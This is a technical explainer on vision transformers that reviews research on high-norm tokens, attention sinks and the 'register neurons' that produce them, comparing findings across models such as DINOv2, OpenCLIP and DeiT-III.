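# Register neurons and other always-active units in vision transformers

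## What are neurons, tokens and registers in a vision transformer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar layers, where they exchange information. People use trained ViTs to classify images, outline objects, estimate depth, and process images for models that also handle text. In many ViTs, a few patch tokens become much longer vectors than the rest partway through the network and receive much of the attention. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, described these "high-norm tokens" and removed them by training models with extra input tokens, which they called registers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a handful of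 "register neurons" that activate at the affected patches across images. It is less clear what these neurons do for the network and whether a network trained differently would need them.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer used in language processing to images with as few changes as possible. A model with 16 × 16-pixel patches cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into the patch's token, a vector whose length D is the width of the model.

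Attention treats its inputs as an unordered set, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark where its patch was in the image. The grid's two-dimensional structure isn't built into the design, but the model learns it in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches end up with similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column.

The model also adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") to the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens. This token starts from the same learned vector for every image and doesn't correspond to a patch. Its final value usually serves as the summary of the whole image. A register token also starts from a learned vector and has no patch, but the model discards its final value. With the four registers that Darcet and colleagues chose, the sequence would have 201 tokens.

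Model names give the size and then the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches. Base has 12 layers and width 768, "Large" has 24 layers and width 1,024, "Huge" has 32 layers and width 1,280, and "giant", which appears in later sections, has 40 layers and width 1,536. Smaller patches mean more tokens, so ViT-B/8 processes 785 tokens for the same image.

### The residual stream, attention and neurons

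Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). A block works on a normalised copy of the token vectors and adds its result to the originals:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

Both blocks add their output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the vector is therefore its starting value plus everything the blocks added. This running sum is called the residual stream. If one layer adds a very large vector to it, that vector stays there until a later layer adds its opposite.

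LN stands for layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of a token's D coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. The blocks therefore receive the direction of a token's vector but almost no information about its length. If a layer adds to a token a fixed vector ten times as long as everything the token held before, the normalised copy looks much the same whatever the patch showed, and the patch's own content is reduced to roughly a tenth of its former strength.

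An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel (12 in ViT-Base, each 64 numbers wide). A head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

where D_h is the width of the head. Token i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. So even where no token holds anything of use to token i, the head still has to hand out its full weight. The exponential also makes the competition steep. If one key scores 5 points above 196 equal rivals, it takes 43% of the weight, and at 8 points above it takes 94%. A token that draws a large share like this regardless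 of its content is an attention sink.

The MLP block works on each token separately. It has a few thousand hidden units (3,072 per layer in ViT-Base, or 36,864 in the whole network), and these are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalised token and passes it through a non-linearity called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squashes negative ones to almost zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, write what neuron n of layer l adds to token i of image I as

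$$e_i^{l,n}(I) = p_i^{l,n}(I)\, w^{l,n}$$

Here p is the activation, a single number, and w is a column of the block's output matrix. After training, w is fixed, so the image changes only how much of it the neuron adds. Since GELU never goes below about −0.17, a neuron can add a large positive multiple of w but only a small negative one.

Each neuron adds a vector whose length is the neuron's activation times the length of w. When several neurons fire at the same token, the length of the total depends on the directions of their vectors. Ten vectors of length 20 add up to a length of 200 if they all point the same way, but only about 63 if they are at right angles to each other. A few neurons are therefore enough to make a token very long if they fire together and their vectors point the same way.

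### Norm maps and attention maps

A token's norm is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A norm map shows the norms of the 196 patch tokens arranged on the image grid. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a feature map and takes the norms after the last layer but before the final layer normalisation, which would even out most of the differences in length.

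An attention map uses the same grid to show how much weight the [CLS] token gives to each patch, normally in the last layer and averaged over the heads. This weight depends on how well the [CLS] query matches the patch's key, and a key can match well even if the patch doesn't have a high norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the attention and norm maps nearly coincide in the giant DINOv2 model, which Darcet and colleagues used for most of their analysis. In the Large DINOv2 model the maps differed, and a patch could dominate the attention map while having an unremarkable norm. Such a patch is an attention sink but not a high-norm token, and a good deal of confusion in this literature comes from using one word for both.

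People care about attention maps because clean ones are useful. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that the [CLS] attention of their model DINO follows the outlines of objects, although it was trained without labels or object outlines. The overview *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that thresholded attention maps from DINO overlap with the true object masks at a Jaccard similarity of 45.9 (100 would be a perfect match), compared with 27.3 for a ViT trained on labels.

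### The training methods that recur

All the models in question share the architecture above, give or take details. They differ mainly in what they learn from.

- DeiT-III learns from human labels. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, worked out a supervised recipe that trains plain ViTs well on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. It multiplies each block's output by a learned scale per coordinate, which does not disturb the neuron formula: the scale simply becomes part of w.
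- CLIP learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to work out which caption belongs to which image, on 400 million pairs. The finished model can classify "zero-shot", by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".
- OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used the same ViT architectures with public data, and their ViT-L/14 came within 0.3 points of the original on zero-shot ImageNet (75.2% against 75.5%).
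- DINO uses images alone. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's own. Hence the name self-distillation.
- DINOv2 keeps that objective and adds one for patches: at positions masked out of the student's input, the student has to match what the teacher computes there. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a giant model of 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million curated images and then distilled the smaller models from it.
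- MAE, the masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides about 75% of the patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels. A small decoder does the reconstruction, and users discard it after training.

The methods also differ in which tokens they apply the loss to. DeiT-III, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO compute it from the final value of the [CLS] token, so it doesn't apply directly to the final values of the patch tokens. DINOv2 and MAE do apply a loss at patch positions.

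The smaller public DINOv2 models were distilled from the giant one, so they are not independent evidence about small ViTs trained from scratch. The same model name can also refer to different sets of weights. For their experiments with registers, Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III and DINOv2 on ImageNet-22k, and OpenCLIP on licensed Shutterstock images, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the public checkpoints.

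### Linear probes and ablations

Most claims about what a token or a neuron does rest on one of two methods. The first is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train on frozen vectors from the network to test what information it can extract from them. Three probes are common. One predicts a patch's position in the grid from its single token, another reconstructs the patch's pixels, and the third predicts the class of the whole image.

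A probe measures whether information is present in a linearly readable form. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information, and it can miss information stored in other forms. For example, He and colleagues trained masked autoencoders (MAE) with decoders of different depths. Under a linear probe on ImageNet, the encoder scored 65.5% when trained with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with an eight-block decoder. When they fine-tuned the whole encoder instead, the two reached 84.8% and 84.9%. The gap in probe scores therefore reflected the format of the information more than what the encoders had learned.

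Ablation means disabling a unit to see what the network loses. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. The choice matters little for most units, but it can decide the result for units that are always on. If a unit's activation stays near 10 on every token and varies by 0.5, zero ablation removes the 10, which later layers may depend on as a constant. Mean ablation keeps the 10 and removes only the variation. But if a neuron's activation is 50 on two tokens in every hundred and zero on the rest, its average is 1, so mean ablation removes the spikes almost as completely as zero ablation does.

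Deleting an activation also has a different effect from moving it. Jiang and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20% when they zeroed the register neurons of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, but did not change when they moved the same activations to an added token outside the image.

A small drop in accuracy after an ablation is harder to interpret than a large one. It is weak evidence that a unit does nothing, because later layers often compensate for the missing part. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in a CLIP ViT-B/32 by mean-ablating all the neurons of layer 9 at once. When they allowed the change to affect the rest of the network's computation, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they removed only the neurons' contribution to the output through later attention heads and held everything else fixed, accuracy was 29.6%.

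### "Always active" and "artefact"

Both of these terms cover several different things, and the distinctions that follow are this text's own, not established usage.

"Always active" can mean that a unit is active somewhere in every image, or that it is active on most tokens. Register neurons are always active in the first sense. For example, a neuron that fires at 4 of 196 patches in every image is active in 100% of images but on only 2% of tokens. The second sense is used mostly in work with sparse autoencoders, models that rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Researchers there often call an entry "dense" when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, so the neuron above would count as sparse. An entry that is active on every token of one image in five would count as dense, even though it is inactive in 80% of images.

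For comparison, each ordinary neuron that Gandelsman and colleagues studied significantly affected less than 2% of images through later attention. GELU almost never outputs exactly zero, so researchers also need a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

"Artefact" has three relevant meanings. It can mean a blemish in a map, such as a bright speck on empty sky in an attention map. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues use the word this way, and anyone can check for such a blemish by looking at the map. It can also mean an avoidable accident of the training recipe, which a different recipe would leave out without making the model worse. Testing for this requires new training runs. Or it can mean a product of the measuring tool, which exists in the sparse autoencoder or the choice of threshold but not in the network. Researchers can test for this by measuring another way.

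A unit can be an artefact in one of these senses and not in the others. Jiang and colleagues hold that the high norms are essential to the computation of the models they studied, and that only their location inside the image is harmful. If they are right, the specks in the maps come from something those trained networks need, though an equally good network, trained differently, might never have needed it.

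## What are high-norm tokens, and which models have them?

In the giant DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens have about ten times the norm of ordinary tokens, make up roughly one in forty patch tokens, and mostly appear in plain background areas such as sky. Darcet and colleagues found them while investigating why DINOv2 did so badly at a task that its predecessor, DINO, did well.

### The failure at object discovery

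The task was object discovery, drawing a box around an object in a photograph without having trained on boxes or labels. LOST, a method Siméoni and colleagues published in 2021, does this using the patch vectors of a trained ViT. For each patch, LOST counts how many other patches have a positive similarity to it, then starts from the patch with the lowest count. It adds similar patches and draws a box around the connected region. A few patches with strange vectors can spoil this, because LOST is likely to start from a patch that resembles almost no others.

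LOST with DINO correctly locates an object in 61.9% of the images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection. Darcet and colleagues got 35.3% with DINOv2 and 11.7% with DeiT-III. They had not expected DINOv2's low score, because the model did well at outlining objects and estimating depth. Jiang and colleagues later got 32.2% from the public DINOv2 Large checkpoint, so the low score wasn't specific to the first group's training run.

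In the last layer, DINO's attention maps were clean, while those of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had isolated bright specks in uninteresting parts of the image. In DINOv2 Large, the specks appeared in every attention head, though more strongly in some than in others, so they weren't caused by one unusual head dominating the average.

Darcet and colleagues then compared the tokens behind the specks with the other tokens at the output of the giant DINOv2. The clearest difference was in their norms. Over a small set of images, most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a separate, small group had norms far above that. They set a cutoff of 150, which put 2.37% of tokens in the upper group, or between four and five patches on a 14 × 14 grid. DINO had no upper group. Darcet and colleagues described the cutoff as "hand-picked" and warned that it could differ between models, but some later work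 has ignored this.

A bad LOST score isn't a reliable sign of high-norm tokens, though. OpenCLIP has them too, and it scored 38.8%, slightly better than DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors from OpenCLIP's attention block, which lack the specks that show up clearly in its keys and queries.

### Where they appear in the image

Darcet and colleagues found that patches that later became high-norm tokens were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. They computed the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and those of its four neighbours right after the first linear map, before any layer had mixed the patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on the same giant model and estimated that high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas, where neighbouring patches are similar.

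The similarity is measured before the first layer, so it comes from the image and can't be a consequence of the high norm. But it doesn't determine which patches become high-norm tokens. A clear sky may fill half the grid with near-identical patches, and only a handful of them become high-norm tokens.

High-norm tokens are also more common near the edges of the image. At some grid positions, more than 20% of tokens exceed the cutoff, compared with 2.37% overall. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers placing their subject in the middle, which leaves the background at the borders.

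In the official DINOv2 model, the high-norm tokens also fell into vertical stripes, probably because of how the training code resized position embeddings. For smaller crops, the code shrank the 16 × 16 map of embeddings to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first, so the training signal reached some columns more than others. When Darcet and colleagues added the smoothing to their own training runs, the stripes disappeared but the high-norm tokens remained.

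### What linear probes can read from them

Darcet and colleagues next tested what information the tokens carry at the output. They trained a linear probe to predict a token's place in the grid, and it was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Its average error was 0.79 grid steps for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones, so its wrong predictions for high-norm tokens were often far off. A second probe reconstructed the pixels of the patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. That is 37% higher, even though high-norm tokens tend to sit on uniform patches, which ought to be easier to reconstruct.

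The third test instead measured how much information tokens hold about the whole image. For each image, Darcet and colleagues picked one normal or high-norm patch token at random and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with normal tokens, 79.1% with high-norm tokens and 87.3% with the [CLS] token. On car models, the corresponding figures were 10.8%, 85.2% and 91.5%. High-norm tokens beat normal ones on all 14 datasets and slightly beat [CLS] on two of them, Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC. Picking different tokens at random changed the aircraft scores by only about half a percentage point.

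The gap was much smaller on ImageNet and on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. High-norm tokens scored 69.0% on ImageNet and 55.1% on Places205, compared with 65.8% and 53.1% for normal tokens. The [CLS] token scored far higher than both, at 86.0% and 66.4%. The claim that high-norm tokens hold global information is therefore well supported for this model, but how much they hold depends a lot on the dataset. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Other researchers dispute that interpretation, as a later section discusses.

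### Two replications

Darcet and colleagues did most of their analysis on a single model, so it was unclear how far their findings applied to others. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the tests on public checkpoints of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III in several sizes, measuring token norms on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For each model, they counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers.

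They found high-norm tokens in all the largest models they checked, and also in some small ones, such as OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Small. OpenCLIP Base had at least as many as OpenCLIP Huge. They found none in DINO, as Darcet and colleagues had reported, or in the Small and Base versions of DINOv2. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model has high-norm tokens. It also depends on how the model was trained.

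In *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) also found high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, and adding registers only partly removed them. The two replications share an author, Konrad Szewczyk, so they aren't fully independent. Still, *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) also describes many bright spots in irrelevant areas of DeiT-III Small's attention maps. That paper studied models run at reduced numerical precision, and the spots moved to other parts of the image when the weights trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k ran at 4 bits.

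The single-token classification test held up best. These are the ImageNet results, in per cent:

| Model | Study | [CLS] | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | Darcet and colleagues | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2 giant | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 Large | Jiang and colleagues | 85.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| OpenCLIP Base | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
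| DeiT-III Medium | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 Small | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The studies trained their classifiers differently, so it is safest to compare rows within a study. For example, Baxevanakis and colleagues trained on 200,000 images, and Jiang and colleagues used a token from the centre of the image as their normal token. Outliers still score higher than normal tokens in every row. DINOv2 Small, which has no separate high-norm group, has by far the smallest difference, as one would expect if the effect comes from real high-norm tokens.

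The position test gave less consistent results. In the giant DINOv2, the contrast was even sharper than before, with 45.5% accuracy for normal tokens and 7.6% for outliers. But in OpenCLIP Base the outliers scored higher (8.2% against 6.8%), and in DeiT-III Medium the two were nearly equal (7.1% and 7.5%). The average distance errors in these two models were also mixed. Always guessing the centre of the image would give an average error of 5.35 grid steps. In OpenCLIP the error was 3.87 for normal tokens and 6.38 for outliers, while in DeiT-III it was 4.29 for normal tokens and 3.88 for outliers. Position is hard to read from any token in these two models, so a loss of position information in the outliers would be hard to detect.

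Pixel reconstruction gave a more consistent result. The error for outliers was higher in all four of these models, by 72% in OpenCLIP Base and 88% in DeiT-III Medium.

Both local tests have a weakness, however. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained one position predictor per model and scored it separately on normal and outlier tokens. If only 2% of the tokens are outliers, the predictor will mostly fit the normal ones. A poor score on outliers could then mean that they store position in a different form, which a probe trained only on outliers might be able to read.

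### High norm and high attention

Darcet and colleagues used "artefact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This causes no confusion in the giant DINOv2, where the attention and norm maps nearly coincide. In DINOv2 Large, however, some patches dominate the attention map but have ordinary norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues proposed calling these "high-attention tokens". They can occur because attention depends on a token's direction and hardly at all on its length.

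In DINOv2 Large, a simpler explanation may be that the two maps use vectors from different points in the network. The last layer computes its attention from the vectors that enter it, while the norm map uses the vectors that leave it. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest patch norm in this model drops in the last layer, which made outliers hard to tell apart from normal tokens there, so they picked their outliers from the second-to-last layer. A token that is very long on entering the last layer and much shorter on leaving it would appear in the attention map but not in the norm map, as Baxevanakis and colleagues describe. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms to another patch, most of the attention moved with them, which also suggests that high norms and attention are closely linked in this model.

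This probably accounts for some of the mismatch, but it is hard to say how much without comparing the attention map with the norms one layer earlier, patch by patch. Baxevanakis and colleagues also mapped the norms after every block of DINOv2 Large. The outliers appeared around the middle of the network, faded for a few blocks and then came back, and very few remained at the output.

The keys, queries and values of the last block differ between models, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no pattern that covered every model. In DINOv2 Large, the odd tokens had unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values. DINOv2 Small also had tokens like this, although most of them looked normal at the output. In OpenCLIP Base, the tokens with high norms at the output had short keys, queries and values.

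What a paper's maps show depends on whether they plot attention or norms. The report of bright spots in DeiT-III Small at low precision comes from attention maps, so on its own it is evidence of high-attention tokens, not necessarily high-norm ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which studies CLIP, describes outlier tokens as having both exceptionally high norms and strong attention from the [CLS] token. The high-attention tokens of DINOv2 Large would not fit that description.

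### What counts as an outlier?

Researchers have used two kinds of cutoff for norms, and both can mislead.

The same norm cutoff doesn't work for every model. Jiang and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2 Large and 75 for OpenCLIP Base. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that most tokens in DeiT-III Small have norms between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token as an outlier.

A percentage cutoff avoids that problem, but it always labels some patches as outliers. The top 2% of a 14 × 14 grid is about four patches per image, whatever the norms are. In DINOv2 Base, the norms form a single narrow, symmetric hump. If such a hump were bell-shaped with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3, the top 2% would start at about 56, so the "outliers" would have norms about 12% above average instead of ten times the average.

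Baxevanakis and colleagues knew this and included DINOv2 Small for contrast. Its "outliers" were just the tokens with the largest norms, and unlike the giant model's, they weren't in uniform areas of the image. Position prediction was still less accurate from these tokens than from normal ones (19.2% against 28.1%), and pixel reconstruction error was 36% higher. Baxevanakis and colleagues call the position differences minor, but the 8.9-point drop is about half the 18.9-point drop that Darcet and colleagues found in the giant model. Weak local information alone therefore can't identify a true high-norm token. The classification test separates the two cases better, with a gap of 1.4 points in DINOv2 Small and 18.3 points in the giant model.

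*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a result. To find out what high-norm tokens represent in DINOv2 Small, the researchers took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms at layer 8. That percentage was the share of tokens with norms above 150 in the giant model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the selected tokens, and its entries mostly responded to background and texture. Switching off the five most active entries changed the final patch vectors very little, lowering their cosine similarity to the originals by 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for an autoencoder trained on all of the model's tokens.

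Varma and colleagues take this as evidence that high-norm tokens serve as a "texture sink". But neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found a separate high-norm group in DINOv2 Small. Both looked at the output, so a group could still exist at layer 8. A fixed percentage would select the same number of tokens whether or not the group exists. If it doesn't, Varma and colleagues are describing ordinary tokens with slightly higher norms than the rest. I would not generalise from their study to the giant model.

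Plotting the norms before choosing a cutoff would avoid most of this. If the norms form two separate groups, any cutoff in the gap between them selects nearly the same tokens, but if they form only one, the number of outliers depends on the cutoff.

Some models fall in between. DeiT-III Small's token norms form a single hump with a long tail from 900 to about 1,400, and Baxevanakis and colleagues describe its norm maps as noisy, without the sharp specks of OpenCLIP Base. They describe DeiT-III Medium inconsistently, listing it among the models with clear artefacts in the main text but reporting only noise in its final norm maps in an appendix. Its highest-norm tokens were nearly ten points better than its normal tokens at classifying the image. A model's highest-norm tokens can evidently carry different information from the rest even when there is no clean gap in norm between them.

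### Swin and PVT

All the models so far keep the same grid of tokens throughout. Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical vision transformers, which merge neighbouring patches in stages, so that the grid shrinks as the vectors get wider. Swin Transformer v2 restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. Pyramid Vision Transformer v2 (PVT) shrinks the grid with convolutions, which combine each patch with its immediate neighbours. Both lack a [CLS] token and average their final tokens to represent the image.

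Both have high-norm tokens, but these behave differently from the ones in plain ViTs. In Swin they form clusters that follow meaningful regions of the image, and they are only slightly more similar to their neighbours than other tokens are. In the Small version of Swin, the 2% of tokens with the highest norms did worse than normal tokens at position prediction (13.4% against 19.4%) but slightly better at pixel reconstruction, where high-norm tokens usually do worse. They were also 2 points better at classification.

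PVT's norms are more like a plain ViT's, forming two groups in every version except the smallest, but its high-norm tokens have different properties. In the b2 version (25.4 million parameters), high-norm patches were no more similar to their neighbours than normal ones. They were worse at classification (63.5% against 69.3%) and at pixel reconstruction, but the probe predicted their position with 100% accuracy, against 37.8% for normal tokens.

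Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that PVT's convolutions preserve position and that its high-norm tokens carry coarse spatial structure. The result may also have a simpler explanation. PVT's final grid can be as small as 7 × 7, and 2% of 49 tokens is about one token per image. If the highest-norm token is in the same position in every image, a probe can get a perfect score by learning that position. Either way, these tokens behave differently from DINOv2's high-norm tokens, so a two-group histogram is not enough to show that two models share a mechanism.

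### Which models have them

High-norm tokens still appear in newer models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that in a test run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without registers for 150,000 steps produced high-norm patches in the sky and other empty areas. They disappeared with four registers, which all the paper's main experiments use. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the problem "substantially more severe" in SigLIP2, a widely used image encoder trained with text, than in DINOv2. The public SigLIP2 checkpoints have no trained registers.

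That paper also reports that registers reduce high-norm artefacts in DINOv2. Its image-generation experiments used the Base model, which Baxevanakis and colleagues consider free of these artefacts. This disagreement may also come from different definitions.

MAE is the clearest counterexample among large models. Darcet and colleagues saw no artefacts in the output of a Large MAE, although they looked at its main patterns of variation and did not plot the norms.

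The table below describes models without registers, and "yes" means that at least one study found high-norm tokens at the output.

| Model | High-norm tokens? | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | No | Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues agree |
| DINOv2 Small | No separate group | Both studies agree; Varma and colleagues label the top 2.37% at layer 8 as outliers anyway |
| DINOv2 Base | Disputed | One narrow hump in Baxevanakis and colleagues; *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* reports artefacts in DINOv2 and used this size |
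| DINOv2 Large | Yes, but few at the output | Clearer one layer earlier (Jiang and colleagues); some high-attention tokens have ordinary norms |
| DINOv2 giant | Yes | 2.37% of tokens above 150; attention and norm maps nearly coincide |
| DINOv3, 7B test run | Yes | Mostly in background areas (*DINOv3*) |
| OpenCLIP Base | Yes | Two clear groups; at least as many as in OpenCLIP Huge |
| OpenCLIP Huge and giant | Yes | Visible in norm maps (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
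| CLIP Large | Yes | Visible in the image encoder of a vision-language model (Jiang and colleagues) |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | More severe than in DINOv2 |
| DeiT-III Small | Yes, as a long tail | Bach and colleagues also report high-norm tokens |
| DeiT-III Medium | Unclear | Noisy norm maps, but the longest tokens classify images well |
| DeiT-III Base | Yes | Visible in the norms of the model that Darcet and colleagues trained |
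| DeiT-III Huge | Yes | Visible in norm maps (Baxevanakis and colleagues) |
| MAE Large | None visible | Darcet and colleagues did not plot its norms |
| Swin v2 | Yes, in clusters | They follow meaningful regions of the image |
| PVT v2 | Yes, except the smallest version | Two groups of norms, but worse than normal tokens at classification |

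## Which neurons create the high-norm tokens?

Jiang and colleagues traced the high-norm tokens of two models to a few dozen MLP neurons, which they called register neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, ten neurons out of about 37,000 are enough to control where the high norms appear. Moving their activations to a different patch makes that patch the high-norm token, and it draws the attention. It is much less clear why the neurons normally fire at one patch of sky and not the one next to it.

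### Where the norms jump

To find which block creates the high-norm tokens, Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm after each attention and MLP block, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. High-norm tokens appeared after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and after the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The paper counts layers from 0, so these are the seventh of 12 layers and the eighteenth of 24.

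Jiang and colleagues also tracked attention sinks by recording the largest attention weight from the [CLS] token to any patch in any head. In both models, this weight rose one layer after the norms did. In the attention maps of DINOv2 Large, the specks appear in uniform regions from around layer 18. We would expect this order if the high norms cause the sinks, but it doesn't prove that they do.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that the [CLS] token receives the most attention in the early layers of DINOv2 Large, DINOv2 giant and a Large OpenCLIP model, and that patches receive the most in deeper layers. So the heads already have a sink for their surplus weight before any patch has a high norm, and the high-norm patches later replace it. In DINOv2 Large, a few heads had a sink on nearly 80% of inputs, while the heads next to them never had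 one.

The layer where token norms jump varies between models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* found severe outliers only in the last few layers of SigLIP2 Base, with the strongest in the second-to-last layer. Finding register neurons in a new model therefore requires plotting the norms by layer first.

### The neurons that fire at outlier patches

Jiang and colleagues then compared the activations of all 3,072 neurons in OpenCLIP's layer 6 at two patches of each image, the one with the highest norm and a random ordinary one. At the ordinary patch, the average activations were spread fairly symmetrically. At the highest-norm patch, most neurons were near zero and fewer than 10 had very high activations, the same ones from image to image.

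DINOv2 Large gave a similar result in layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out at the outlier patch. The contrast with ordinary patches was less clear because the distribution there was also skewed. Some neurons in that layer are apparently quite active on ordinary patches, which is a problem for the search method described below.

The paper next maps where single neurons activate across the whole image. The three neurons it shows for each model fire at every outlier patch, including those with less extreme norms, and hardly anywhere else. When the outliers appear in different places in another image, the neurons fire there instead, so they can't simply be responding to a particular position in the grid.

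In OpenCLIP, some neurons in layers before layer 6 already fire at the patches that will become outliers, while those patches still have ordinary norms. The network therefore determines which patches will become outliers at least one layer before their norms rise.

### The search algorithm

To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues score every neuron by its average activation at outlier patches. They run a small set of images through the model and mark the patches whose norm exceeds a cutoff. For neuron n of layer l, the score is

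$$s_{l,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{l,n}(I_i,p)$$

where M is the number of images, O_i is the set of outlier patches in image I_i, and a is the neuron's activation at patch p. The algorithm computes this for all neurons up to a chosen layer and returns the ones with the highest scores. An image with one outlier counts as much as an image with ten.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
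|---|---|---|
| Norms jump after the MLP of | layer 6 | layer 17 |
| Neurons that stand out in that layer | fewer than 10 | fewer than 25 |
| Norm cutoff for outlier patches | 75 | 150 |
| Layers searched | 0 to 5 | 0 to 17 |
| Neurons in those layers | 18,432 | 73,728 |
| Register neurons selected | 10 | 45 |

In OpenCLIP, the search for register neurons stops one layer before the jump in norm, so the ten it finds can't include the handful that stand out in layer 6. Jiang and colleagues report that changing neurons in layer 5 or earlier automatically changes the activations in layer 6. The early neurons add something to a patch's vector, and the layer 6 neurons respond with output that makes that vector very long. In DINOv2, the search includes layer 17, where the jump occurs, so its 45 neurons may include both kinds.

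The score has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out activations at ordinary patches. A neuron with an activation of 10 on every token would rank above one with an activation of 8 at outliers and zero elsewhere, although only the second neuron's activation indicates where the outliers are. Subtracting the average activation at ordinary patches would fix this, and it would matter more in DINOv2, where some neurons are also very active at ordinary patches. Second, the score leaves out the neuron's output vector, so a very active neuron with tiny output weights could be selected even though it contributes almost nothing. Some of the ten or the 45 may be neurons like this. Jiang and colleagues moved the neurons' activations as a group, so the experiments don't show how many of the neurons are needed.

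Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, objected to a different feature of the search, its reliance on hand-picked layers and settings specific to each architecture. They select layers by measuring how strongly each weight matrix W amplifies its actual input:

$$\mathrm{NFN}(W;x)=\frac{\lVert W z(x)\rVert}{\lVert W\tilde z(x)\rVert}$$

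Here z(x) is the vector that enters the matrix for image x, and z̃ is a random vector of the same length. A ratio near 1 means the matrix has much the same effect on the real input as on noise, and a high ratio means it amplifies the particular directions the input contains. Hong and colleagues average this ratio over 1,000 ImageNet images and keep the five layers with the highest averages. They then rank neurons in the two preceding layers by mean absolute activation at outlier patches and take the top 32 or 64.

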